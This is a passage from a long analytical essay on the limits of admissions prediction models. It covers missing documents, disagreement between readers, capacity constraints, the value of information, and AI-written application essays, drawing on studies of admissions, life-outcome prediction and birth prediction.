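Hansol Lee and colleagues, who proposed showing admissions staff pools instead of individual probabilities, studied 13,248 applications that a selective US university received in 2019–20. Staff read every application, but they used test scores to sort applicants into three pools and started with the top one. When the pandemic led the university to make test scores optional, it needed another way to decide which applications to read first.

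The researchers trained a model on 80% of the applications and tested it on the other 2,650. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes/no rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each applicant had 1,434 inputs, including grade average, class rank, family background and the words in short descriptions of activities and honours. The researchers removed the SAT and ACT scores to imitate a test-optional year. They had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts, school reports or the essays applicants write for this college.

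The model probably did not use the wording of the personal essay, though the paper is unclear about this. Applicants send the same essay to every college they apply to through the form. The researchers list it among the form's data fields and say that they considered everything on the form except identifying details. But the only texts they describe converting into inputs are the activities and honours, and they later name personal essays among the materials missing from the model.

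The model predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, not how well the applicant would do there. Even a letter that accurately predicted a student's success could therefore improve the model's prediction only if it influenced the admission decision or reflected something else that did. The researchers also counted applicants who withdrew as not admitted, and a letter is unlikely to show that an applicant will accept a place elsewhere.

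The university's test-based rule put 1,509 of the 2,650 test applicants in the top pool. That pool included 82.5% of the 309 applicants the university later admitted, or about 255 people. The 1,509 applicants with the highest model scores included 91.9%, or about 284. Much of the improvement depended on inputs such as race, sex, citizenship and parents' education. Without them, the model's figure fell to 87.1%.

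The scores were also reasonably well calibrated. The researchers divided the test applicants into ten equal pools by score, and their chart shows that the average score in each pool was close to the share admitted. They report a correlation of 0.998 between the two, and slightly lower correlations for women and for under-represented minorities. Correlation alone is weak evidence of calibration, since it would be perfect even if every predicted rate were double the real one.

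### What the spread of scores can show

Most of the applicants the university rejected had low scores, while the scores of those it admitted were spread across the whole range. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had limited information about who gets admitted. They suggested that the final decisions may have depended largely on the letters, essays and transcripts, and that the model's uncertainty was therefore largely epistemic.

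But a spread like this can appear in any calibrated model of a selective process, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. In the first section's invented example, model A was perfectly calibrated, yet half of the admitted applicants had scores of only 5% or 20%. If the college had instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score, we would expect the same spread, and no document could have reduced the uncertainty.

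The study includes one direct test of a missing input. The researchers had removed SAT and ACT scores from the model's inputs, and when they put them back, the share of admitted applicants in the top pool rose only from 91.9% to 92.6%, or about two more people out of 309. The university had long used these scores to organise its reading, yet they added little to what the model could already predict from the other inputs. The share in the top pool is a coarse measure, however, because it ignores changes in ranking within that pool, which holds 57% of all applicants. We also can't infer from this result how much the letters would add.

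### Readers who disagree

Some of the uncertainty may come from the people who make the decisions. Rothstein (2022), in *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions*, analysed an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, that allows a rough estimate of how often readers disagree. Two people read each application, usually for only a few minutes, and score it "Yes", "Possible" or "No". In 2016–17, the university invited some applicants, mostly borderline ones, to send recommendation letters. The first reader scored the file before any letters arrived, and the second reader had the letters. After the university had made its decisions, a third person read the file without the letters for about 10,000 of these applicants.

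The first and third readers, neither of whom had the letters, gave different scores to 35% of applicants. The second and third readers, only one of whom had the letters, differed on 41%.

If readers had assigned their scores at random, in the same proportions as they actually did, the first pair would have agreed by chance on about 43% of applicants and the second pair on 38%. The first pair's actual agreement was 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the second pair's was 34%. By either measure, most of the disagreement existed without the letters.

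These figures are approximate. The third readers could see the first readers' scores, which may have influenced their own. They were also stricter than the second readers, possibly because standards had shifted. Berkeley hires dozens of temporary readers, so a college with a small permanent staff might be more consistent.

Still, if readers with much the same documents often disagree, even a model with every document in the file could not fully predict their scores, because some of the uncertainty would come from which reader an applicant got. At Berkeley, the admissions staff also had to choose among applicants with the same pair of scores, and they did so in bulk, without considering each file carefully.

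### Places that depend on other applicants

A college with limited places can also reject someone because of who else applied. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Few cellists apply, so the department admits them all, along with the same number of violinists, and gives the remaining places to bass players. If one more cellist applies, the department admits that cellist and one more violinist instead of two bass players. The new application changes the results of three other applicants, although their own files are unchanged.

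Hansol Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their model, which treats each decision as independent. They note that admitting one cellist can lower the chances of the others, because an orchestra needs players of every instrument.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect with data on applications to 199 New York City high-school programmes. These programmes publish their admission rules, so the researchers could simulate whom each would admit from any set of applicants. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, using inputs chosen to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. They then gradually replaced those applicants with 2022 applicants, keeping the rules the same.

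The models became less accurate as the applicants changed. Accuracy fell even for the 2021 applicants who remained, whose own records were the same as in training, because they now faced different competition. The size of the drop depended on the rule:

- When a programme admitted everyone above a fixed threshold, with no limit on places, accuracy stayed roughly constant.
- When a programme filled its places from a single ranked list, accuracy hardly fell.
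- When a programme combined several lists, such as separate ones for students with low, medium and high grades, accuracy fell further.

A single list is easy to predict because a newcomer can only displace the last person admitted. With several lists, who loses a place depends on which list the newcomer joins. A model that gives each applicant one score cannot represent this, even if it ranks everyone and selects the top of the list. A selective college that wants a varied class is probably more like the programmes with several lists, although its rules are unwritten and nobody can simulate them exactly.

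This uncertainty comes from missing information about other applicants. A college that calculates its scores after the deadline already has the other applications and could in principle take them into account. Reading one applicant's letters would reveal little about the others. The 2023 admissions study also could not measure the effect of changes in the applicants from year to year, because its training and test applications came from the same year. Its scores might be less accurate for the next year's applicants.

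### Adding the essays and letters

A more direct test of the conjecture is to give a model the missing documents. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing for Essays*, using 14,915 applications from 2022–23 to a selective US university. They trained ten models to predict admission, varying which texts the models received and whether the inputs included gender and race.

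They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant the university admitted has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant it did not admit. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly.

| Texts added | AUC without gender and race | AUC with gender and race |
|---|---|---|
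| None | 0.809 | 0.884 |
| Personal essay | 0.804 | 0.887 |
| College-specific essays | 0.829 | 0.887 |
| Recommendation letters | 0.796 | 0.884 |
| All of these | 0.821 | 0.892 |

With gender and race included, adding all the texts reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from 11.6% to 10.8%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The letters alone added nothing. Among the 10% of test applicants with the highest scores, the share the university admitted rose from 29.1% to 29.4%, or about one more person out of nearly 300.

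Jinsook Lee and colleagues suggest that the texts may contain little information that grades, test scores and activities don't already provide. If so, reading them would remove little uncertainty.

The other explanation is that the models could not make good use of the texts. The researchers represented each document by its word frequencies and a mixture of 20 topics, which lose most of the meaning. For example, "the best I have taught" and "not the best I have taught" have nearly the same word frequencies. In the models without gender and race, adding the letters reduced the AUC from 0.809 to 0.796. Extra information can't make the best possible model worse, so this drop probably reflects the difficulty of learning from many noisy inputs. The same difficulty may have hidden some of the benefit of the texts in the other models.

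Rothstein had better data for isolating the effect of letters, because readers had scored the same applications with and without them. He used the number of words on various topics in each letter, along with features such as its length, to predict whether the reader with the letters would give a higher score than the reader without them. This gave him an index of letter strength. An applicant at the 25th percentile of the index had a 25% chance of getting a higher score from the reader with the letters, compared with 33% for an applicant at the 75th percentile.

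But the index added little to a model that already included the other two readers' scores, a summary of the applicant's academic record and whether the applicant came from a disadvantaged group. It raised the share of variation the model explained from 43.8% to 44.2% for the second reader's scores and from 25.4% to 25.5% for admission decisions.

This index also depends mostly on word counts, so it probably misses some of what the readers noticed. No index could explain all the variation, because some of it comes from disagreement between readers. The small gains therefore set a loose lower limit on the value of the letters in each study. Neither study measured the effect of adding transcripts, which Hansol Lee and colleagues also named as a possible source of the missing information.

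Better methods can extract more information from short texts. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used a language model and other text-analysis tools to make predictions from essays that children had written at age 11 about their aspirations. The essays predicted how much education the children eventually completed about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data. All three sources together explained 38% of the differences in education. This suggests that word counts are a poor basis for concluding that essays contain little information, but it doesn't show that admissions essays would improve an admissions model, which already has the applicant's grades and predicts a different outcome.

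### Thousands of inputs and poor predictions

If missing inputs are the main problem, a dataset with very many inputs should allow accurate predictions. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the competition in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half the families, they also provided six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

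The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

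The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams had the same variables and could have lacked the same important facts, so their agreement doesn't mean that the remaining error was due to chance.

To find out what the data had left out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They focused on grades and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. They also divided the average squared error of a prediction f(X) of an outcome Y into two parts:

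E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part, which they call irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people with identical inputs X. The second part, learning error, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. More training cases can reduce only the learning error. Despite its name, irreducible error includes the effects of missing inputs, and the interviews suggested several ways it can arise.

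One girl, Lola, had a grade average of 3.75 out of 4, but the model had predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents helped enrol her in a better school. Survey questions could have covered this support, so the missing information already existed when she was nine. Another girl, Hennessey, had an average of 1.25, but the model had predicted 2.71. She had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer didn't capture how often the two fought, or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

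Other important events happened after the researchers collected the inputs. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy named Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 that term instead of the predicted 3.15, then recovered after his mother made him work upstairs. No survey at age nine could have recorded these events, so the uncertainty they caused did not come from missing inputs.

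In the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. Each missing fact tended to matter for only one or two children. Asking about all of them would add many more inputs, with only 2,121 children to learn from. Even a model that used just 1,000 inputs, singly and in pairs, would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

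Interviews can't show how large each source of error is. A family's explanation of a bad year may sound convincing afterwards even if many children with the same experience did well. The researchers reduced one source of bias by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades or the model's prediction. But 40 families are too few to estimate how much a helpful neighbour usually matters.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the competition had chosen outcomes that were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, they used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure usually predicted little better than a simple one.

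Researchers disagree about whether such results reveal a limit to prediction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) offers another possible explanation, which is that there were few families relative to the number of variables. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling error irreducible when it is irreducible only with the information now available. They argue that nobody can say how predictable an outcome is until researchers have measured everything relevant perfectly and found the right model. Their criticism of the label is fair, but it is too strict as a rule for research, because researchers know enough about the role of chance in some outcomes to estimate part of the limit.

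### A question that records could not replace

Births are one such outcome, and they also let us compare adding cases with adding inputs. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models were trained on about 4 million people from government records that cover the whole population. Others were trained on fewer than 1,000 people from a survey that asked about health, values and whether they intended to have children.

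The organisers used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. For the best survey model, these shares were 91% and 66%, giving an F1 score of 0.76. For the best model using government records, they were 55% and 64%, giving 0.59. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. When the researchers corrected for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. The survey model still had a lower average squared error when both models made predictions for the same people.

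Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and removing intentions from two of the stronger survey models substantially reduced their performance. The government records did not include intentions, and training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved accuracy. The model using these records was therefore much like an admissions model that has data on many past applicants but lacks an important document.

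To estimate how much uncertainty would remain even with the right inputs, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. The chance events were whether a couple conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, and whether contraception failed. A model given the three inputs scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best model using the real survey scored 0.76. The difference could come from facts missing from the survey, weaknesses in the models, or chance events that the simulation left out, such as a couple separating.

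## When is the score enough to act on, and when must the missing material be obtained?

A missing document can account for much of the uncertainty in a score and still not be worth reading. A college reads files to make better decisions, so a letter that makes staff more certain but could never change their decision has no practical value. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before, not counting the time and money spent learning it.

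### What opening a file is worth

Suppose the programme in the 30% example gains 1 by admitting someone who does well, loses 1 by admitting someone who does not, and gets 0 from a rejection. It has room for everyone worth admitting. If it uses only the score, admitting an applicant yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so it should reject everyone in both groups.

In group A, reading the files changes the decision for applicants whose files are strong. They have a 90% chance of doing well, so admitting one yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Admitting an applicant with a weak file yields −0.8, so the programme still rejects them and gets 0. Since a quarter of the files are strong, reading is worth ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2 per applicant. In group B, admitting anyone yields −0.4 whatever their file contains, so reading never changes the decision and is worth nothing.

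The programme can now compare these values with the cost of reading. The table gives its total net gain from reading either the 1,000 files in group A or all 2,000 files.

| Cost per file | Net gain from reading group A | Net gain from reading everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.12 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.25 | −50 | −300 |

If staff can't tell the groups apart, reading a file is worth 0.1 on average, so it is worthwhile only when it costs less than that. At a cost of 0.12, they should read group A's files if they know who is in that group, and otherwise read none. The score is 30% for everyone and can't separate the groups, which is why an estimate of each applicant's missing-input uncertainty is useful.

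In general, if a stands for the possible actions, u(a, Y) for the payoff from an action when the outcome is Y, x for the recorded inputs and Z for the missing one, then

Value of Z = E[maxₐ E(u(a, Y) | x, Z)] − maxₐ E(u(a, Y) | x)

The first term is the average payoff from choosing the best action after learning Z, and the second is the payoff from the best action without it. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends the same comparison to doctors considering another diagnostic test, which may be expensive or invasive. It traces the idea in medicine to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980.

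The value of reading a file depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the loss from admitting someone who fails were 9 instead of 1, admitting someone with a strong file would only break even (0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), so reading would be worth nothing. Reading would also be worth nothing if the loss were only 0.1, because the programme would then admit people with weak files too. The files in group A remove 0.12 of the variance in all three cases, and hard confidence stays at 75% because it doesn't depend on the stakes.

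Other measures of an input's worth also leave out the decision. *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?* (2026) proposes judging an expensive input by how much it narrows a prediction interval at the same coverage. In the earlier exam example, having a student's test score narrowed the interval from 8.2 marks either side to 4.9. This is a sensible way to compare inputs before anyone knows what the predictions will be used for. But if the pass mark is 50 and the model predicts 80, the college would make the same decision with either interval.

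### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change what the person does. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated this result in an unpublished note, and argues that Hosiasson had too, in a 1931 paper.

Someone who has read a file can still do whatever they would have done without reading it, so on average reading it can't lead to worse results. If some possible contents would make another action better, reading it leads to better results on average. Individual decisions can still turn out worse. Of the 250 applicants with strong files in group A, 25 would do badly, and the programme would not have admitted them if it had relied on the score.

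The theorem has several conditions:

- The information costs nothing, in money, time or delay.
- The decision maker updates their probabilities correctly and then picks the action with the highest expected value.
- Getting the information does not itself affect the outcomes that matter for the decision.
- The decision maker has definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to people whose beliefs are too vague for single numbers, on the plausible theories of how such people should decide.

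Admissions offices fail to meet the first condition whenever they pay readers, and tired or biased readers violate the second. The theorem also treats the contents of the file as fixed, but applicants who know what a college looks for can change what they send, for example by withholding low test scores. A college may also have good reasons not to use information that would improve its predictions. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, defends the rule that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence, but discusses its apparent conflict with anti-discrimination demands about information such as an applicant's sex.

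### Better predictions, similar decisions

The best evidence on how an extra input affects admissions decisions comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*. Their data cover 13,092 applications to a two-year master's programme in public policy at a selective US university, from nine admissions rounds between 2013 and 2024. They removed and restored applicants' scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admissions. The outcome was a student's average grade in the first-semester economics and statistics courses, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

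They also used transcripts, recommendation letters, CVs and essays, which most admissions models leave out. Language models from OpenAI turned these documents into 396 measures, such as an applicant's grade in microeconomics, their years of work experience and how strongly a recommender endorsed their quantitative skills. The researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees on eight of the nine rounds and predicted grades in the remaining one, repeating this for each round. They then simulated a programme that admits the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted grades.

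Each row of the table gives the results when more inputs are added to those in the row above. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and actual grades. The last column is the share of all applicants whose decision would change if the model included GRE scores.

| Inputs besides the GRE | R² without GRE | R² with GRE | Class average without GRE | Class average with GRE | Gain in average | Decisions changed |
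|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous grade average | 8% | 31% | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.108 | 20.1% |
| Strength of previous university | 18% | 35% | 3.58 | 3.63 | 0.051 | 13.4% |
| Transcript details | 24% | 36% | 3.61 | 3.64 | 0.032 | 10.7% |
| Letters, CVs, essays and English tests | 24% | 35% | 3.62 | 3.64 | 0.028 | 9.5% |

In the second row, adding the test nearly doubles R², but it raises the average grade of the admitted class by only 0.051 points, about a sixth of the step from a B+ to an A−. With all the documents included, the gain is 0.028 points.

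The last two rows also give some evidence about the unread letters. Once the model had the transcript details, adding the letters, CVs and essays left R² at 24%. This is a fairer test of their content than the word counts in the earlier admissions studies, because a language model can use the meaning of a sentence. But the test covers only grades in two quantitative courses, so a letter could reveal a great deal about someone's leadership without improving these predictions.

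### Why the gain is so small

Gaebler and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. If actual and predicted grades follow a joint normal distribution, and the programme admits a share p of its applicants, then the gain in the class average from using the better model is

σ · (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

Here σ is the standard deviation of grades among all applicants, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between predicted and actual grades without and with the extra input. The last factor is the average of the top share p of a standard normal distribution. It depends only on how selective the programme is, and equals 1.4 when p is 20% and 2.1 when p is 5%.

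Take the second row of the table. The correlations are the square roots of the R² values, so they are 0.43 without the GRE and 0.59 with it. The paper equates a gain of 0.028 points with about 0.09 standard deviations, which implies that σ is about 0.31. The predicted gain is therefore

0.31 × (0.59 − 0.43) × 1.4 ≈ 0.07

The simulation gave 0.051. The formula correctly predicts a small gain but overestimates it somewhat, perhaps because these courses have only a few possible grades and none above an A.

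Doubling R² does so little because the gain depends on the correlation, which rises by much less than R², and on the spread of grades, which is narrow since most students get a B+ or an A−. Even with a perfect predictor, the class would average only 0.31 × 1.4 ≈ 0.43 points above the average applicant.

A second reason is that most changes in a prediction don't move an applicant across the cut-off. If the test lowers someone's predicted grade from 3.9 to 3.8, the programme still admits them. The applicants who do cross are mostly close to the cut-off, where one person is nearly as good a choice as another.

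The averages, however, understate how much the change affects applicants. Both simulated policies admit 20% of the pool, so when 9.5% of decisions differ, half of those applicants gain a place and half lose one. Over the nine rounds, each group has about 620 people, and nearly a quarter of all places go to different people. To produce an overall gain of 0.028, the students who gain places must average about 0.12 points more than those they replace. A programme might reasonably decide that this improvement doesn't justify requiring a test, but an applicant who loses a place might disagree.

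### How far the result carries

Only 2,159 of the applicants enrolled, so the researchers used multiple imputation to fill in grades for the other 84%. The estimates could be wrong if applicants who didn't enroll differ in ways that the files don't record. The researchers repeated the analysis on enrolled students alone, whose grades they knew, and found a gain of 0.014 points, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.044. This is consistent with a small effect, although enrolled students are a selected group.

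More selective colleges may gain more from the same improvement. By the formula, a college that admits 5% of its applicants should gain about one and a half times as much as one that admits 20%. But in the simulations with all the documents, the gain was practically the same at admission rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The researchers also simulated a policy closer to the programme's real one, which scores applicants from 4 to 20 on academics, leadership, service and receptiveness. The class chosen without the GRE averaged 15.5 and the class chosen with it 15.7, while the applicants whom staff had admitted averaged 14.9. The comparison with staff is biased in the algorithm's favour, because models assigned the ratings and the simulated policy picked the applicants with the highest ones, whereas staff made their own judgements.

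Research at other institutions shows that an input's value depends on who applies. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores predicted academic outcomes at highly selective colleges with a slope four times as steep as that of high-school grades, and concluded that tests provide information not found elsewhere in the file. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues, 2026) found that high-school grades were four to six times as predictive of graduation as SAT scores at broad-access public universities, where leaving out the scores reduced accuracy only slightly. Both studies measure predictions, but Gaebler and colleagues' results suggest that in either setting, leaving out the scores would affect decisions less than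 accuracy.

### Ordering, flagging and rejecting unread

What a college loses by acting on the score also depends on what happens to people with low ones.

If staff use the scores only to decide which files to read first, an applicant with a low score and a superb letter will still have their file read, though perhaps late, when few places are left. The reader can then correct the score. Staff might do better to order files by the value of reading them rather than by score. Applicants with scores of 2% and 98% may both need less attention than one near the cut-off, and in the 30% example everyone in group A should come before everyone in group B.

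A college that can't get through the list has to choose between hiring readers and improving the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) examines a similar choice for programmes that look for the people in greatest need. In the paper's model, small improvements in accuracy help most when predictions are very poor or nearly perfect. Among larger improvements, expanding screening capacity helps more than raising accuracy.

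A second use is to flag applicants whom the staff may have overlooked. Hansol Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the model's decisions with those of admissions staff to reveal human blind spots. Staff would read all the files as usual, then look again at high-scoring applicants they had rejected. A mistaken flag leads at worst to a wasted second reading. There could be many wasted readings, because the model doesn't have the damaging letters that led staff to reject some applicants. Flagging also doesn't help applicants whom both the model and a hurried reader underrate.

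Rejecting applicants without reading their files is much riskier, because nobody can notice a mistake. The college never sees a strong letter, and the rejected applicant earns no grades there that could show the model was wrong. A college could test this by reading a random sample of low-scoring files. If staff read 300 and would have admitted none of those applicants, the share they would admit among all low-scoring applicants is probably below 1%. That might be good enough, although at a rate of 1%, 10,000 rejections would include 100 people the staff would have admitted.

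### The Texas admissions tool

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model to decide how closely to read each application to its PhD programme. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe training the model on 1,467 past decisions and using it to score 588 new applicants. The model's inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities and the words in recommendation letters.

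The committee gave a full review to the 148 applicants with middling scores. For the 27 highest and 413 lowest, a reviewer only had to check the score, which took about a fifth of the time. Reviewers were instructed to look for publications, awards and the reputations of letter writers, which they knew the model had no information about. If they disagreed with the score, they did a full review.

A check that picks out the strong files is a practical answer to the problem of the two groups. Suppose a full reading costs 0.12, the average value of a file is 0.1, and staff can't tell group A from group B. Reading every file loses money, but a reliable check that costs 0.024 would be well worth making.

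The developers estimate that the tool cut the committee's work from 549 hours to 145, and 362 of the files needed only a check. The model's largest errors were among the files it scored lowest. Reviewers rated some of these as average, and Waters and Miikkulainen suggest that publications may be one reason. The committee still rejected many of these applicants. The tool could also identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections.

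These results probably overstate the tool's accuracy. Reviewers saw its score before making their own judgement, and when they accepted it after a check, the developers counted the two scores as identical. Reviewers who agreed too readily would therefore have made the tool look more accurate than it was.

The department stopped using the tool in early 2020. In a statement published by Texas Standard, the university said that changes in data and software had made the tool hard to maintain, and that at least one faculty member had evaluated applicants at every stage. In a tweet that December, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the department gave another reason, the potential to encode bias into such systems.

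Commercial products now offer something similar for applicants at the top of the list. Higher Ed Dive describes one from Student Select that sorts applicants into three tiers by likelihood of admission, so that staff can approve the top tier more quickly. Staff could then admit an applicant without anyone having read a damaging letter in the file.

### An objection to deciding by prediction

Some researchers think that institutions should generally not base such decisions on predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define their target as systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then base decisions about them on those predictions. The definition covers a model that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not the Texas tool, which imitates past admissions decisions. Wang and colleagues say,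 however, that models of this second kind inherit most of the faults of human judgement.

They raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight systems they examined:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome that developers can measure is often not what the institution cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the model will judge.
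- Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately.
- Accuracy differs between groups, and changing the algorithm can't fix this.
- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the time saved.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called these systems "presumptively illegitimate" and proposed that developers should have to prove a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they argue instead that these systems fail on their own terms.

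Human admissions decisions have faults too. They can vary with a reader's mood or the weather, and Rothstein's data from Berkeley showed how often two readers disagree. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who studies AI in admissions at the University of Pennsylvania, told Higher Ed Dive that there is little good data on how well the present system works, and that it could make sense to introduce algorithms gradually if they perform better.

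This reply is persuasive about accuracy. It answers the objection about contesting a decision less well, because an applicant whose file was rejected unread can fairly complain that the college ignored the evidence they sent, even if its readers would have made more mistakes. The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose therefore seems right for unread rejections. It is harder to justify for deciding which files to read first, since a college has to read them in some order, and sorting them by test score also needs a defence.

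### When the score is less informative about some people

Missing information can also affect one group of applicants more than another. Suppose a college receives 1,000 applications from familiar schools and 1,000 from unfamiliar ones, and 300 people in each group would do well. For the familiar schools, the model has enough information to give a quarter of applicants a score of 90% and the rest 10%. For the unfamiliar schools, it gives everyone 30%, and the scores are calibrated in both groups.

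| Cut-off | Familiar schools: admitted | Of the 300 who would do well | Unfamiliar schools: admitted | Of the 300 who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 250 | 225 | 1,000 | 300 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the college rejects every good applicant from an unfamiliar school. With a cut-off of 20%, it admits all of them, along with 700 people who won't do well. Applicants about whom the model has less information are therefore not always at a disadvantage. They tend to be when a college is selective, because an applicant then needs strong evidence to stand out from the average.

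In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag divided differences in error between groups into parts due to bias, variance and noise. They argued that developers should often collect more data instead of constraining the model. Collecting more cases reduces variance, but if the noise is greater for one group because the model lacks an important input, developers need that input. In the example, reading the files from the unfamiliar schools might let the college find the 300 good applicants there, whereas lowering the cut-off for those schools would admit good and bad applicants alike.

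Test scores are sometimes such an input. Sacerdote and colleagues found that high-achieving applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores. A policy that leaves out scores can hurt these applicants even if it hardly changes the average quality of the class.

In Gaebler and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, including the GRE hardly changed the mix of students by race, gender or previous university. Gaebler and colleagues also show mathematically that a less accurate model tends to favour the group with the highest average grades, even when it is equally accurate within every group. With perfect predictions, the programme would admit roughly twice as many students from the lowest-ranked fifth of universities, though their share of the class would rise by only a few percentage points. Including the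 GRE produced little of that increase.

### When a machine wrote the essay

The value of reading a text also depends on whether it is evidence about the person who sent it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial AI detector on essays from 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although the programme forbade it. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so it seldom mistakes human writing for AI.

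The essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. But in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants without them. The gap was about 1.5 percentage points per essay, or 3.5 points for a typical user. Isley and colleagues adjusted for hundreds of facts about each applicant but can't rule out other differences.

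Readers may therefore be reacting to how an essay was written, and they often guess wrong. In an experiment, five admissions officers rated essays, about half of which were written by AI. When they thought an essay was more likely AI than human, their judgment matched an AI detector's result only 68% of the time. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. Reading the essay can therefore unfairly lower an honest applicant's rating, an error that the score alone would not contain.

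In the 30% example, imitation can quickly destroy the value of reading files. Suppose that a fifth of the applicants in group A with weak files, 150 people, learn to produce files that look strong, while their chance of doing well stays at 10%. The programme now receives 400 strong-looking files, 240 from people who will do well and 160 from people who won't. Reading the files is then worth 0.08 per applicant instead of 0.2. If a third of the applicants with weak files learn to do this, only half of the people with strong-looking files will do well, and reading is worth nothing.

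Something like this seems to have happened on the website Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied short written proposals for coding jobs. Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success among the workers they hired.

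Galdin and Silbert also used the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The effect was large because employers had little else on the site to help them identify good workers. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

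A college usually has more information available. It can ask for a supervised essay, or give more weight to material the applicant did not write, such as transcripts from their school or university. In Gaebler and colleagues' data, transcripts accounted for nearly all of the improvement in grade predictions that came from reading the documents.

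## Do people who can read the missing material make good use of the score?

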